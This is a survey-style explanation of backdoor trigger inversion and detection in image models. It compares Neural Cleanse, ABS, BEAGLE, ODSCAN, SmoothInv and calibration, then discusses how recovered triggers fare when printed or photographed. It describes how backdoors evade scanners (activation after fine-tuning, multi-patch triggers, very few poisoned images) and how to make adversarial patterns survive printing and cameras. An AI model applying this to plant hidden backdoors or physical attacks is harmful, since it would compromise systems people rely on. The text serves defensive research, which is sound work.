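Hu and colleagues wanted to limit the number of separate pieces in a mask without restricting its shape or position. A plain count of pieces, like the L0 norm, has no useful gradient, so they used persistent homology, a technique from topology that also measures how distinct each piece is.

The mask can be pictured as a landscape in which each pixel's mask value is its height. As water covering the landscape slowly drains, islands appear at the peaks, grow, and merge when the land between them emerges. For each island, the method records the water level at which it appeared (its birth) and the level at which it joined a higher island (its death). A large difference between these levels means the island is a clearly separate piece of the mask.

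Take a strip of five pixels with mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. Islands appear at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. At 0.4 the fourth pixel emerges and joins the island born at 0.5 to the one born at 0.7. At 0.2 the second pixel joins that combined island to the highest one. The two lesser islands therefore have differences of 0.1 and 0.5. The topological loss adds the squares of these differences for every piece except the most distinct one, $p^*$:

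$$L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_{p\neq p^*}\big(\text{birth}(p)-\text{death}(p)\big)^2$$

In the example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Gradient descent reduces it by lowering each lesser peak and raising the lowest point between that peak and its higher neighbour. If no other loss term affected the result, the strip would settle at 0.9, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. That is a single piece, but four of its five pixels are only partly covered.

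The topological loss therefore removes scatter but still allows faint masks, since a mask with the same low value everywhere has a loss of zero. It also allows a thin line across the whole image, which counts as one piece. Hu and colleagues address both problems with a further penalty, the sum of the average mask value and the mask's horizontal and vertical spread. Some of the compactness in their results must come from that penalty.

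### Several candidates, and what they did for detection

Unlike Neural Cleanse, this search does not aim at a particular label. It lowers the probability of the correct label until the model gives some other answer, which avoids a separate search for every possible target. But the image may then end up in whichever class is nearest, so the search could miss the target label entirely. To reduce this risk, Hu and colleagues run the search three times with a diversity term in the loss:

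$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{j<i}\lVert m\Delta-m_j\Delta_j\rVert_2$$

Here $m_j\Delta_j$ is the trigger from round $j$, and $i$ is the current round. A small neural network then classifies the model as clean or backdoored using features of the recovered triggers, such as their size, position, number of pieces and effectiveness. Hu and colleagues trained this network on models known to be clean or backdoored. The table gives AUCs for the TrojAI rounds.

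| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ABS | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| TABOR | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The trained network accounts for much of this lead. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse, their AUC in round 4 fell from 0.92 to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. They acknowledge that access to labelled models explains part of their advantage.

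Removing the topological loss but keeping the trained network lowered the AUC in round 4 from 0.92 to 0.89. Searching for only one candidate, which makes the diversity term irrelevant, lowered it to 0.85. The drop of 0.03 from removing the topological loss means little by itself, because results varied by about 0.04 to 0.06 between test splits. But Hu and colleagues repeated that comparison with six sizes of training set, from 25 to 800 models, and the topological loss raised the AUC every time, by 0.03 to 0.06. This is reasonable evidence of a small improvement in detection. The loss also shortened the search from about 50 iterations to 30.

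A comparison with K-Arm, whose search is based on Neural Cleanse, gives less reason to think that compact triggers are necessary. K-Arm and the new method both had accuracies of 89% to 91% over the four rounds, although Hu and colleagues took K-Arm's figures from its own paper, which used a slightly different test. In an example they show, their recovered trigger looks better than K-Arm's, so a cleaner trigger did not lead to noticeably higher accuracy. Unlike TABOR, they did not measure overlap with the planted triggers, so their evidence on appearance consists of such examples.

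### Moving the outline of a single region

A stricter approach makes scattered masks impossible. *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, presents a scanner for object detectors, networks that draw labelled boxes around the objects in an image. According to the paper's slides, a trigger's effect can depend on its exact shape, and ordinary trigger inversion cannot handle special shapes such as triangles. The scanner therefore uses a polygon function to control the region the recovered trigger occupies.

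A generic formula, which need not be the one in ODSCAN, shows how a search can adjust an outline by gradient descent. Let $d_k(i,j)$ be the distance from a pixel to the $k$-th side of a triangle, positive on the inner side and negative on the outer side. The mask is

$$m_{i,j}=\prod_{k=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d_k(i,j)}}$$

Well inside the triangle, every factor is close to 1, so the mask is too. Beyond any side, at least one factor is close to 0, which brings the mask close to 0. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharp the edges are, and they must be slightly soft because a perfectly sharp outline would give no gradient. The search now adjusts six numbers, the coordinates of the three corners, whereas Neural Cleanse would adjust 50,176 mask values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The result is always a single region, and its interior is solid unless the triangle is very small or thin.

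Only pixels near the triangle's edges affect how its outline moves, so a triangle that starts far from any useful area may get no guidance towards it. A scanner of this kind would probably have to try several starting positions.

The outline carries over directly to image classifiers because it needs only the gradient of a class score. Much of the rest of ODSCAN does not, because it deals with problems specific to detectors. SSD-300, a common detector, proposes 8,732 boxes per image, so the scanner must identify which of them a trigger might affect. Detectors also discard duplicate boxes in a step that interrupts the gradient. A classifier produces one set of scores, so neither problem arises.

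Compact patches are easy to find even in clean models, which the slides list as another difficulty that classifiers share. Restricting the search to a polygon rules out scattered false triggers but not compact ones.

### Triggers of an unexpected form

Any preference about trigger shape is a guess about what the attacker did. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested existing scanners on five kinds of backdoor to show what happens when that guess is wrong. Each test had 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the accuracies, with BEAGLE's own scanners in the last column.

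| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS, patch search | ABS, filter search | BEAGLE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch that works on all classes | 88% | 93% | 80% | 98% |
| Patch that works on one class | 53% | 83% | 58% | 90% |
| Nashville filter | 55% | 68% | 90% | 93% |
| Toaster filter | 45% | 58% | 60% | 88% |
| WaNet (slight bending) | 65% | 65% | 55% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse did well only on patches that work on images of all classes. In the example shown, the trigger it recovered looked very similar to the planted polygon. Its failure on patches that work on only one class is unrelated to their shape, because a search over images of all classes can miss any such trigger.

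ABS models a filter as a linear change of colours, which fits the Nashville filter but not Toaster. A scanner that searches for filter triggers can therefore still miss one if its model of a filter is too narrow.

On a WaNet model, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern so large that it resembled an ordinary feature of the target class. Adding it to an image was like pasting a cat onto a photograph to make a classifier answer "cat". The filter search in ABS found a transformation that succeeded on only 20% of images. The mask-free search of Tao and colleagues showed that small local patterns can still reveal a WaNet backdoor, but such a pattern would mislead an observer about what the attacker had planted.

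A preference for compactness works worst on triggers that are dispersed by design. A reflection attack blends a second picture, such as a hallway, into the whole photograph, as if the camera had taken it through glass. If the second picture contributes 30% of every pixel, the correct mask is 0.3 everywhere. On a 32-by-32 image, that mask has an L1 norm of about 307, so a size penalty pushes the search away from it, and a polygon with a solid interior could not reproduce it.

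The topological loss would penalise a trigger made of separate pixels. For 16 isolated, fully covered pixels, the loss is 15, because each piece except the main one contributes 1. Hu and colleagues multiply this loss by 10, which gives 150, while the term that rewards changing the model's answer can improve by at most 1. The search would have to join the pixels or find another pattern, even though the scattered pixels were the correct trigger. For filters, Hu and colleagues run a second search that adjusts a colour transformation and does not use the topological loss. They would add another search for any further type of trigger.

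ODSCAN has also done poorly on attacks outside its original tests. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces a rival scanner, DistScan, and compares it with ODSCAN on attacks it calls scene-level. ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every setting, no better than chance, while DistScan averaged 96% on two combinations of dataset and detector. On 360 further models with other attacks, ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.58 and DistScan 0.87. These figures come from DistScan's developers, and they do not show how much of ODSCAN's poor performance is due to the polygon rather than its other assumptions.

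BEAGLE learns the trigger's form from captured attacks instead of guessing it. It takes about ten triggered images per model, separates each into a clean image and a trigger, and summarises the triggers' typical size, position and colours. It then adds loss terms that steer the search towards similar triggers. Cheng and colleagues used three backdoored models of each type for this step and tested the resulting scanners on different models. For patches that work on all classes, BEAGLE was 98% accurate (39 of 40 correct), compared with 88% (about 35 of 40) for Neural Cleanse. Accurate information about the trigger can therefore improve detection as well as the appearance of the triggers found, though BEAGLE uses much more information than a preference for compact shapes.

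Without captured attacks, defenders usually run a separate search for each known type of trigger and flag the model if any search succeeds. Teams in TrojAI could tune these searches because the organisers announced the types and sizes of triggers before each round. A defender checking a model from an unknown supplier has to decide which types to try, and each extra search increases the chance of flagging a clean model.

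## What does the pattern found prove about the model?

If a scan finds a small pattern that sends nearly all images to one label, anyone who can add that pattern to an image can make the model give that label. This is a weakness whatever caused it. Calling the model backdoored implies that somebody trained the weakness in, and how strongly the pattern supports that claim depends on how large such patterns are in models nobody has tampered with.

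### The smallest adversarial patch

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe Neural Cleanse as a search for the smallest adversarial patch, and note that an attacker can fool any image classifier with a large enough patch. Therefore only the size of the pattern found, not its existence, can be evidence of tampering. To draw a conclusion from the size, a defender needs to know how small a pattern would have worked on the same model trained without tampering. Nobody has that version, so Neural Cleanse instead compares the pattern's size with the sizes of the patterns it finds for the model's other labels. This comparison is fair only if no label would have been unusually easy to force without tampering.

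Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an ImageNet classifier to respond to a single pixel. A one-pixel pattern that worked on most images would be strong evidence of tampering. Size is weaker evidence for larger patterns, because attackers also plant much larger triggers and clean models can have fairly small ones.

### Small patterns in clean models

On clean ImageNet models, the mask-free search of Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors of 432 to 822 pixels. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) studied four backdoored models that take images of the same size. Two of them had planted triggers of 900 and 1,126 pixels, so some natural backdoors are smaller than some planted triggers. The comparison is rough, because the natural backdoors only had to work on one source class and succeeded on 62% of images on average, but no single size limit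 would separate the two groups.

Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans and trace them to misleading shortcuts in the training data. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, for instance, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. They warn that an attacker could exploit a natural Trojan just like a planted one, which makes the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. The antler-like patterns that ABS recovered from clean models are another example of natural Trojans.

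In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) show how this leads a scanner to a wrong result. They ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 classifier and examined the airplane class, for which no attacker had planted a trigger. The search found a pattern with near-perfect success, but the model classified the images as airplanes because the search had more or less drawn an airplane on each one. They report that Neural Cleanse could find highly successful patterns for any class on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

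If such a pattern is small, the scanner may flag a clean label as backdoored. The scanner may also miss a backdoor if its search on the real target label finds a natural pattern, like the wing in the ABS experiments, instead of the planted trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum were more concerned about missed backdoors.

### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

Their remedy, which they call calibration, supplies an approximate version of the missing clean model. It works as follows:

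1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted images. The training keeps the copy accurate and its weights close to the original, but pushes its internal representations away from the original ones. This should disable behaviour that the trusted images do not call for, such as a backdoor.
2. For each label, the defender searches for a trigger that fools the original model but not the repaired copy.
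3. The label's suspicion score depends on how differently the two models respond to that trigger.

With $f$ for the original model, $f^*$ for the repaired copy, $c$ for the candidate label and $y$ for the correct one, the search minimises

$$\ell\big(c,\,f(x\oplus T)\big)+\ell\big(y,\,f^*(x\oplus T)\big)$$

where $x\oplus T$ is the image with the trigger added and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. An airplane-like pattern makes the first term small. But the repaired copy can still recognise airplanes, so the second term stays large and the search has to look elsewhere. The formula has no penalty on size, so the method does not rely on planted triggers being small.

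Suppose an airplane-like pattern makes the original model classify 98% of images as airplanes and the repaired copy 90%, a gap of 8 percentage points. A planted trigger with rates of 98% and 3% has a gap of 95 points. The published pseudocode instead subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy from the original model's success rate, so a planted trigger that has no effect on the copy would score close to zero. Anyone reimplementing the method should probably measure the gap in how often the two models predict the candidate label.

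The table gives the AUC of the calibrated search for six attacks, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Planted trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially optimised pattern | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WaNet (slight bending) | 0.65 | 0.63 |

For patch triggers, the calibrated search outperformed Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images that Lukas and Kerschbaum tried. But on CIFAR-10, an AUC of 0.76 means that a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in about a quarter of random pairs. The ImageNet figures are better but less certain, because the patch experiments there used only three models per setting. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute the low ImageNet result for WaNet to the weakness of the attack, whose trigger worked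 on only 20% of images. They give no such reason for the adversarially optimised pattern, which worked on 46%.

Calibration also requires the repair to succeed. If the copy still responds to the planted trigger, the search will avoid it, just as it avoids the airplane. When the trusted images amounted to 1% of the ImageNet training data, the Adaptive Patch trigger still worked on 48% of images after the repair. With 2.5%, none of the six triggers worked on more than 5%. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, since weaknesses may remain that the defender doesn't know how to test for.

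### Comparing the trigger with the class's own features

Ex-Ray, which reduced the antler problem in ABS, needs no repaired copy because it checks whether the recovered trigger works through the same neurons as the class's own features. Suppose 12 neurons separate dogs from deer and 10 carry the trigger's effect. If the two sets share eight neurons, the trigger probably imitates the features of a deer. If they share only one, the trigger produces the answer "deer" mostly through neurons that the model seldom uses to recognise real deer.

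Tampering is more likely when the pattern shares few neurons with the real class, but low overlap does not prove it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a clean model can also respond to universal perturbations, which look like no object and might have low overlap too. Ex-Ray might also miss a real backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention an earlier attack whose triggers consist of existing features. If an attacker chose features typical of the target class, the overlap could be large and Ex-Ray might dismiss the backdoor as natural.

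### Trying the pattern on other images

Neural Cleanse requires its pattern to work on many images from the start, so the pattern's success on them is no surprise. Sun and Kolter begin with a single image and use the others as a test. Their method, SmoothInv, has three steps:

1. The defender adds random noise to the image 40 times and averages the class probabilities that the model gives to the noisy copies:

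$$G(x)=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}F(x+\delta_i)$$

Here $F$ returns the model's probabilities and $\delta_i$ is the noise in copy $i$. Changes that work only at exact pixel values tend to cancel out in the average, while a planted trigger strong enough to survive the noise still has an effect.

2. Gradient descent adjusts a change $p$ to the image, over 400 steps, so that $G$ gives the candidate label a high probability. The search uses no mask and no size penalty. It only limits the L2 norm of $p$ to 5 or 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

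3. The defender adds the same $p$ to other clean images and counts how many of them get the candidate label.

Every label's pattern has the same size limit, so size cannot identify the target label. The suspicious label is the one whose pattern also works on other images. In the table, the planted triggers' L2 norms are averages over images, while both recovery methods used one image.

| Planted trigger | Pixels | L2 norm | Success, planted | Success, Neural Cleanse | Success, SmoothInv |
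|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TrojAI polygon | 1,126 | 47.5 | 100% | 12% | 88% |
| Coloured square | 900 | 25.1 | 54% | 16% | 88% |
| Pixel pattern | 9 | 3.1 | 99% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 1 | 1.0 | 80% | 0% | 99.5% |

These are averages over ten starting images. For each image, Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of settings and kept the most successful pattern. Neural Cleanse was not designed to work with one image, so its low figures are weak evidence of how it normally performs. Patterns built for ordinary labels hardly worked on other images, and this difference was enough to identify the target label in all four models.

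All four models were backdoored, however, so the experiment does not show how often the test would wrongly flag a clean one. A natural backdoor, by definition, works on many images. If SmoothInv produced antlers for the label "deer", they would probably work on other images too, as a planted trigger does. The test is good at rejecting changes tailored to one image, but it does not show whether a widely effective pattern was planted or natural. Sun and Kolter add that the method does not apply to image bending or Instagram filters, probably because a small L2 change describes such triggers poorly.

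### Many triggers for one backdoor

SmoothInv also returned different patterns for the same backdoor. On the model with the nine-pixel trigger, Sun and Kolter started from four images: two photographs with uneven backgrounds, a plain white image and a plain black one. The patterns succeeded on 82%, 75%, 100% and 100% of images. All four appeared in the top left corner, where the planted trigger belonged, but none matched it exactly. On the model with the coloured square, SmoothInv produced small separate patches of red, green and blue. Those colours occur in the planted square, but the patches appeared in different places on different images.

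Some recovered patterns succeeded on more images than the planted trigger did. For the single pixel, this may be because SmoothInv could make a change at least five times as large by L2 norm. Size does not explain the result for the coloured square, which had an L2 norm of 25.1 and succeeded on 54% of images, while the recovered patterns had a norm of at most 10 and succeeded on 88%. The model with the coloured square had only two classes, which probably made it easier to fool.

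*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) argues that many alternative triggers work on a backdoored model, so people other than the attacker can exploit it. A high success rate therefore does not show that a recovered pattern is the planted trigger. A defender who has recovered five effective patterns may not have the one the attacker intends to use, and an investigator who searches the training images for any of the five may find nothing. Features that recur in several recovered patterns, such as a position or colour, are better clues to the planted trigger than any one pattern.

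This also matters for repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum used triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse to retrain backdoored models with the correct labels. On ImageNet, the planted patch still worked on 83% of images after retraining with 1% of the training data, and on 62% with 5%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 13% and 10%. Each figure comes from a single run. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that the recovered triggers were often too unlike the planted ones to be useful for repair, even when the mask was small, so a scan can correctly identify a backdoored model without accurately recovering its trigger.

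### When a scan finds nothing

A defender can check a recovered trigger by stamping it on new images, but has no equivalent check for a scan that finds nothing suspicious. The search shows that some pattern of a certain size works, but it cannot show that no smaller pattern does.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with an ImageNet classifier that labelled 99.94% of images containing a small pixel pattern as "hen". The mask that Neural Cleanse recovered from it was larger than the one from a clean model. The shortcut argument still held, because the planted pattern was a small working trigger. The search failed to find it, contrary to the assumption that gradient descent ends up near the smallest possible pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images was only 0.9% lower, too little to alert a buyer.

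*Neural Cleanse* also missed the backdoor in *DF-LoGiT*, which tested a vision transformer with 1,000 ImageNet classes. To save time, the scan covered only 100 labels, including the real target, "goldfish". "Goldfish" was not among the five most suspicious labels, whose masks covered between 52.6% and 52.9% of the image and had success rates of at least 99.89%. These masks were so similar in size that the outlier test could not single out a label.

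The researchers then limited the mask to 2% of the pixels, slightly more than the 1.5% that the planted trigger covered. The scan now flagged "pencil sharpener" with an anomaly index of 3.05, well above the usual threshold of 2, but the recovered pattern succeeded on only 0.03% of images. The pattern for "goldfish" never succeeded. A defender who looked only at the index would have identified the wrong label as the backdoor's target.

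Neural Cleanse relies on each useful pixel bringing the search a little closer to the target label. The trigger planted in this model had three separate patches, and the backdoor activated only if at least two were present. Part of one patch would have had little effect on the target's score, so gradient descent had almost no gradient to follow.

The unrestricted scan may also have been poorly tuned. It used a $\lambda$ of 0.01. If the penalty were a plain sum of mask values, fully covering 52.6% of a 224-by-224 image would add about 264 to the loss, more than any reduction in cross-entropy could offset. Either the masks were extremely faint or the penalty was much weaker than in the original method. Scanning the unaltered model with the same settings would help to show how much of the failure was due to the backdoor.

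*Poison-then-Hide* breaks a different assumption, that the model a defender scans behaves like the one people will eventually use. The attacker releases an image encoder whose backdoor becomes active only after somebody else fine-tunes it on clean data. In the main defence tests, the clean data were aerial photographs in 45 classes. Before fine-tuning, the trigger succeeded on 0.01% of images, so Neural Cleanse had practically no active backdoor to find, and it flagged none of five such encoders.

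After fine-tuning, the trigger succeeded on 87% of images, but Neural Cleanse flagged only one of the five models, and the real target was not among that model's five most suspicious classes. It flagged none of ten clean models. The planted trigger was a faint change that could extend over the whole image, so the assumption of a small mask did not hold either. The settings may have contributed here too, because the search could stop once the average probability of the candidate label reached 99%, whereas Wang's original code continues to shrink the mask after reaching its target.

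*Poison-then-Hide* reports that CLIP-Inspector flagged all five CLIP models that had the same kind of backdoor, and that its repair reduced the trigger's success rate to about 2%. A negative result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence of what another would find.

A backdoor can also escape detection when the attacker used very few poisoned images. With five poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, Lukas and Kerschbaum's patch trigger worked 69% of the time, but even their calibrated search had an AUC of only 0.56. With 20 images, the trigger worked 99% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.80.

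Proving that a model has no small trigger would require a different kind of method. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the model's output. This would rule out both planted and natural triggers, but only below that size and only for the chosen way of measuring it. It would not cover a backdoor that responds to something already in the scene, such as a car in a rare colour. Some small changes should also alter the output, since a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7.

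### What TrojAI concluded about scanners

Reese and colleagues compare trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it on any images. Weight analysis is faster and worked best on smaller models when the defender had a reference set of other models. It became much less effective on large, complex networks, while trigger inversion held up better as models grew. Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of data to another, so a method that works on images may not work on text.

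The Purdue group's AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 on the early image rounds is good, but it does not establish whether an individual model is backdoored. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, and that 10 of 1,000 models on a public repository contain a backdoor. The scanner would flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Of the 892 models it passed, one would be backdoored. That low proportion applies only to attacks like those used to measure the scanner, and an attacker who knows the scanner has good reason to choose another kind.

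Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but no single safeguard is sufficient. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team test models before using them in critical systems. They also advise checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs while a model is in use and monitoring it continuously for unusual behaviour.

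## What must a pattern survive to work as a real object?

A recovered trigger is an array of numbers. To use it in front of a camera, an attacker has to print it and attach it to an object. The camera then photographs the object, and software crops and resizes the photograph into a new array. Each step can change the pattern, and most steps damage an isolated pixel more than a solid block.

Whether a pattern works as a real object depends partly on how large each pixel is on that object. If a sign 75 cm wide exactly fills a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers a square 2.3 cm wide on the sign. In a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, the square is 3.3 mm wide. A block of 4 by 4 pixels would be a sticker 9.4 cm wide in the first case and 1.3 cm wide in the second.

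### Printing the colours

Printers can produce only some of the colours an image file can contain, and they reproduce even those inexactly. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames to mislead face recognition systems. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This was much larger than the faint changes they had computed for whole faces, which averaged 1.7.

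Many recovered triggers contain changes smaller than this printing error. A white pattern with a mask value of 0.05 brightens a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 134. With a mask value of 1, it brightens the pixel to 255, which is still clearly visible after an error of 20 or 30. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with printed stickers and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. That figure does not show how large the differences were.

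The surface also introduces errors, since glossy paper reflects lamps and rough material scatters light. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tested printed decals on scale-model vehicles seen from almost directly above, lists the printer and the printed material among the possible causes of a drop in success rate from simulation to physical tests. But its data cannot show whether the rate dropped at all, because the simulated rate was 12.1% and the physical sample was so small that the true physical rate could have been as high as 13.3%.

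Faint patterns can survive printing if the search for them takes printing into account. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) altered six photographs by at most 4 out of 255 per colour value. When they used an ordinary search, the classifier misclassified all six digital files but only three of the printed images. They then printed and photographed the images at every step of the search and calculated the loss from the photographs. To get a gradient, they treated the printer and camera as if they had changed nothing. With this search, the classifier misclassified all six printed images.

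Xu and colleagues had a much easier task than using a faint trigger on a real object. They printed the entire picture, background included, computed separate changes for each image, and counted any wrong answer as a success. Printed markers also let their software align each photograph closely with the original file.

### From the object back to an array

The sign covers fewer camera pixels as it gets farther away. If it spans 64 pixels at 10 m, it spans 32 at 20 m and 16 at 40 m. Viewing it from the side narrows it further, by half at 60 degrees from straight on. The lens and the filter in front of the sensor blur the image slightly, and each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it.

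The table shows the percentage of contrast that a white dot and a white 4-by-4 block on a black sign keep after some of these changes, each applied separately. Before each change, the sign spans 32 camera pixels and both marks line up exactly with the pixel grid.

| Change | One-pixel dot | 4-by-4 block |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much light | 1 pixel at 50% | 16 pixels at 50% |
| View from 60° to the side | 1 pixel at 50% | 8 pixels at 100% |
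| Twice the distance | 1 pixel at 25% | 4 pixels at 100% |
| Blur over 3 by 3 pixels | 9 pixels at 11% | 4 pixels at 100%, weaker edges |
| Half-pixel shift in both directions | 4 pixels at 25% | 9 pixels at 100%, weaker edges |

The half-pixel shift is the most common of these changes, because nothing aligns a sticker with a camera's pixels. After the shift, the dot covers a quarter of each of four pixels. The block overlaps 25 pixels. It fully covers the inner nine, half of each of the 12 along the edges, and a quarter of each of the four at the corners.

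Several changes usually happen together. In half the light and after a half-pixel shift, the dot's contrast falls from 1 to 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 could easily hide it, while the middle of the block would still have a contrast of 0.5.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, photographed printed images at a range of distances to see how they changed. Most earlier attacks had simulated distance only by shrinking the pattern, and the real photographs differed increasingly from this simulation as the distance grew. The researchers' model also includes haze, which shifts all colours towards that of the sky, and the ways a camera changes the image: its filter blurs, its sensor averages, and its processing adjusts contrast and sharpness. Only the coarse parts of a pattern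 remain visible at long distances. Coarse shapes that work at 40 m can conflict with those that work at 4 m, so a pattern may have to lose some of its effect at one distance to work at the other.

A camera's image processing can determine whether an attack works. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that fooled a classifier only when the image went through one particular camera's processing. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites evidence that differences between cameras can strongly affect how reliably a patch works.

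Cropping and resizing then move the pattern again. If the software draws a box 10% wider than the sign, the sign spans 29 of the crop's 32 pixels, and a mark near its edge moves by about 1.5 pixels. Enlarging a small crop cannot restore detail that the sensor has averaged away. Shrinking a large crop averages neighbouring pixels or, in the crudest methods, keeps some and discards the rest, so an isolated dot may disappear completely.

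The strip of six pixels used earlier to explain scatter also shows how a shift affects the class score. The smallest mask, which covered pixels 1 and 3 fully and pixel 5 by 43%, just reached the required score of 2.0. Shifted half a pixel to the right, it covers the first four pixels by half and the last two by about 21%, so the score falls to 1.21. After the same shift, the solid run over pixels 1 to 4 scores 1.90, just short of the target, and a run of five pixels would still score 2.40.

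### Transparency, and film on the lens

A mask value of 0.1 has no simple printed equivalent because it describes transparency. The stamped pixel is 90% original image and 10% pattern, so its colour depends on the original pixel. With a white pattern, a pixel of brightness 40 becomes 61.5 and one of brightness 200 becomes 205.5, and an opaque sticker of one colour cannot match both.

As a partial substitute, an attacker could print a slightly lighter shade on a surface of known, uniform colour, although a change of 5.5 is well below the average printing error that Sharif and colleagues measured. Another partial substitute is to cover a tenth of the area with opaque white. On a 75 cm sign that fills a 32-pixel crop, each pixel covers a 2.3 cm square, so the attacker would put a white square about 7 mm wide inside each one. This would approximate a mask value of 0.1 if the camera or the resizing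 averages over the whole pixel.

Film on the camera is a more direct way to produce transparency. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and placed it over a lens. The lens cannot focus on something so close, so an opaque dot appears in the photograph as a translucent, blurred spot. They describe its effect as

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\gamma,\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\max}\,e^{-d^{\beta}}$$

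where $x$ is the original pixel, $\gamma$ the colour of the dot and $d$ the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by its squared radius. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the spot fades at its edge. The first part is the stamping formula from Neural Cleanse, with $\alpha$ as the mask and $\gamma$ as the pattern.

But a film can produce only a few of the masks that Neural Cleanse can return. Li and colleagues photographed 50 printed dots to measure the opacity, radius and softness they could achieve, then fixed those values. They searched only over the position and colour of each dot, using up to ten dots and choosing from ten colours. The optics ruled out fine detail, and they could not print a white dot. Even so, in video from a real camera, the film made the classifier give the chosen wrong answer about half the time, averaged over five pairs of classes.

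A faint, broad and smooth recovered trigger might work as a film on the camera lens, but faint separate pixels would blur into one another. The film stays in the same place relative to the image frame, as a Neural Cleanse mask does. That advantage disappears if software first crops the image to an object, since the film's spots then fall on a different part of each crop. The attacker also needs access to the camera, whereas someone putting a sticker on a road sign does not.

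The survey also describes attacks that place a coloured film between the lens and the object or use a projector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) also describes translucent lens stickers printed with raindrop-like patterns. Unlike an ordinary sticker, all of these can change the background as well as the object.

### Pixels that fall outside the object

The mask in Neural Cleanse extends over the whole image, including the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that an attacker cannot alter the background of a road sign or rely on it to stay the same, because it changes with the camera's position. They use a fixed mask to restrict their search to the sign's surface.

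A stop sign that just fills a square crop covers about 83% of it and leaves a triangle of background in each corner. At 32 by 32 pixels, the two short sides of each triangle are about nine pixels long. A 4-by-4 white square in the bottom right corner, like the one in the Neural Cleanse experiments, would lie entirely outside the sign. To reproduce it physically, someone would have to place a white object behind the sign, and the object would line up with that corner from only one direction.

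A defender can check whether a recovered trigger would fit on an object as a sticker by laying its mask over the object's outline in several test images. If strong pixels fall on the background in most of them, the trigger is less likely to work as a sticker, even if it works well when added digitally.

### Penalties for unprintable colours and sharp detail

People who design physical attacks include the expected damage in the search itself. Sharif and colleagues add two penalties to the loss. One is the non-printability score, which for a pixel of colour $\hat p$ is

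$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

where $P$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce. The score is zero if the pixel exactly matches any of them. With only two printable greys, 0.1 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.9 scores 0 and a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. To find the set, the researchers printed a large palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30.

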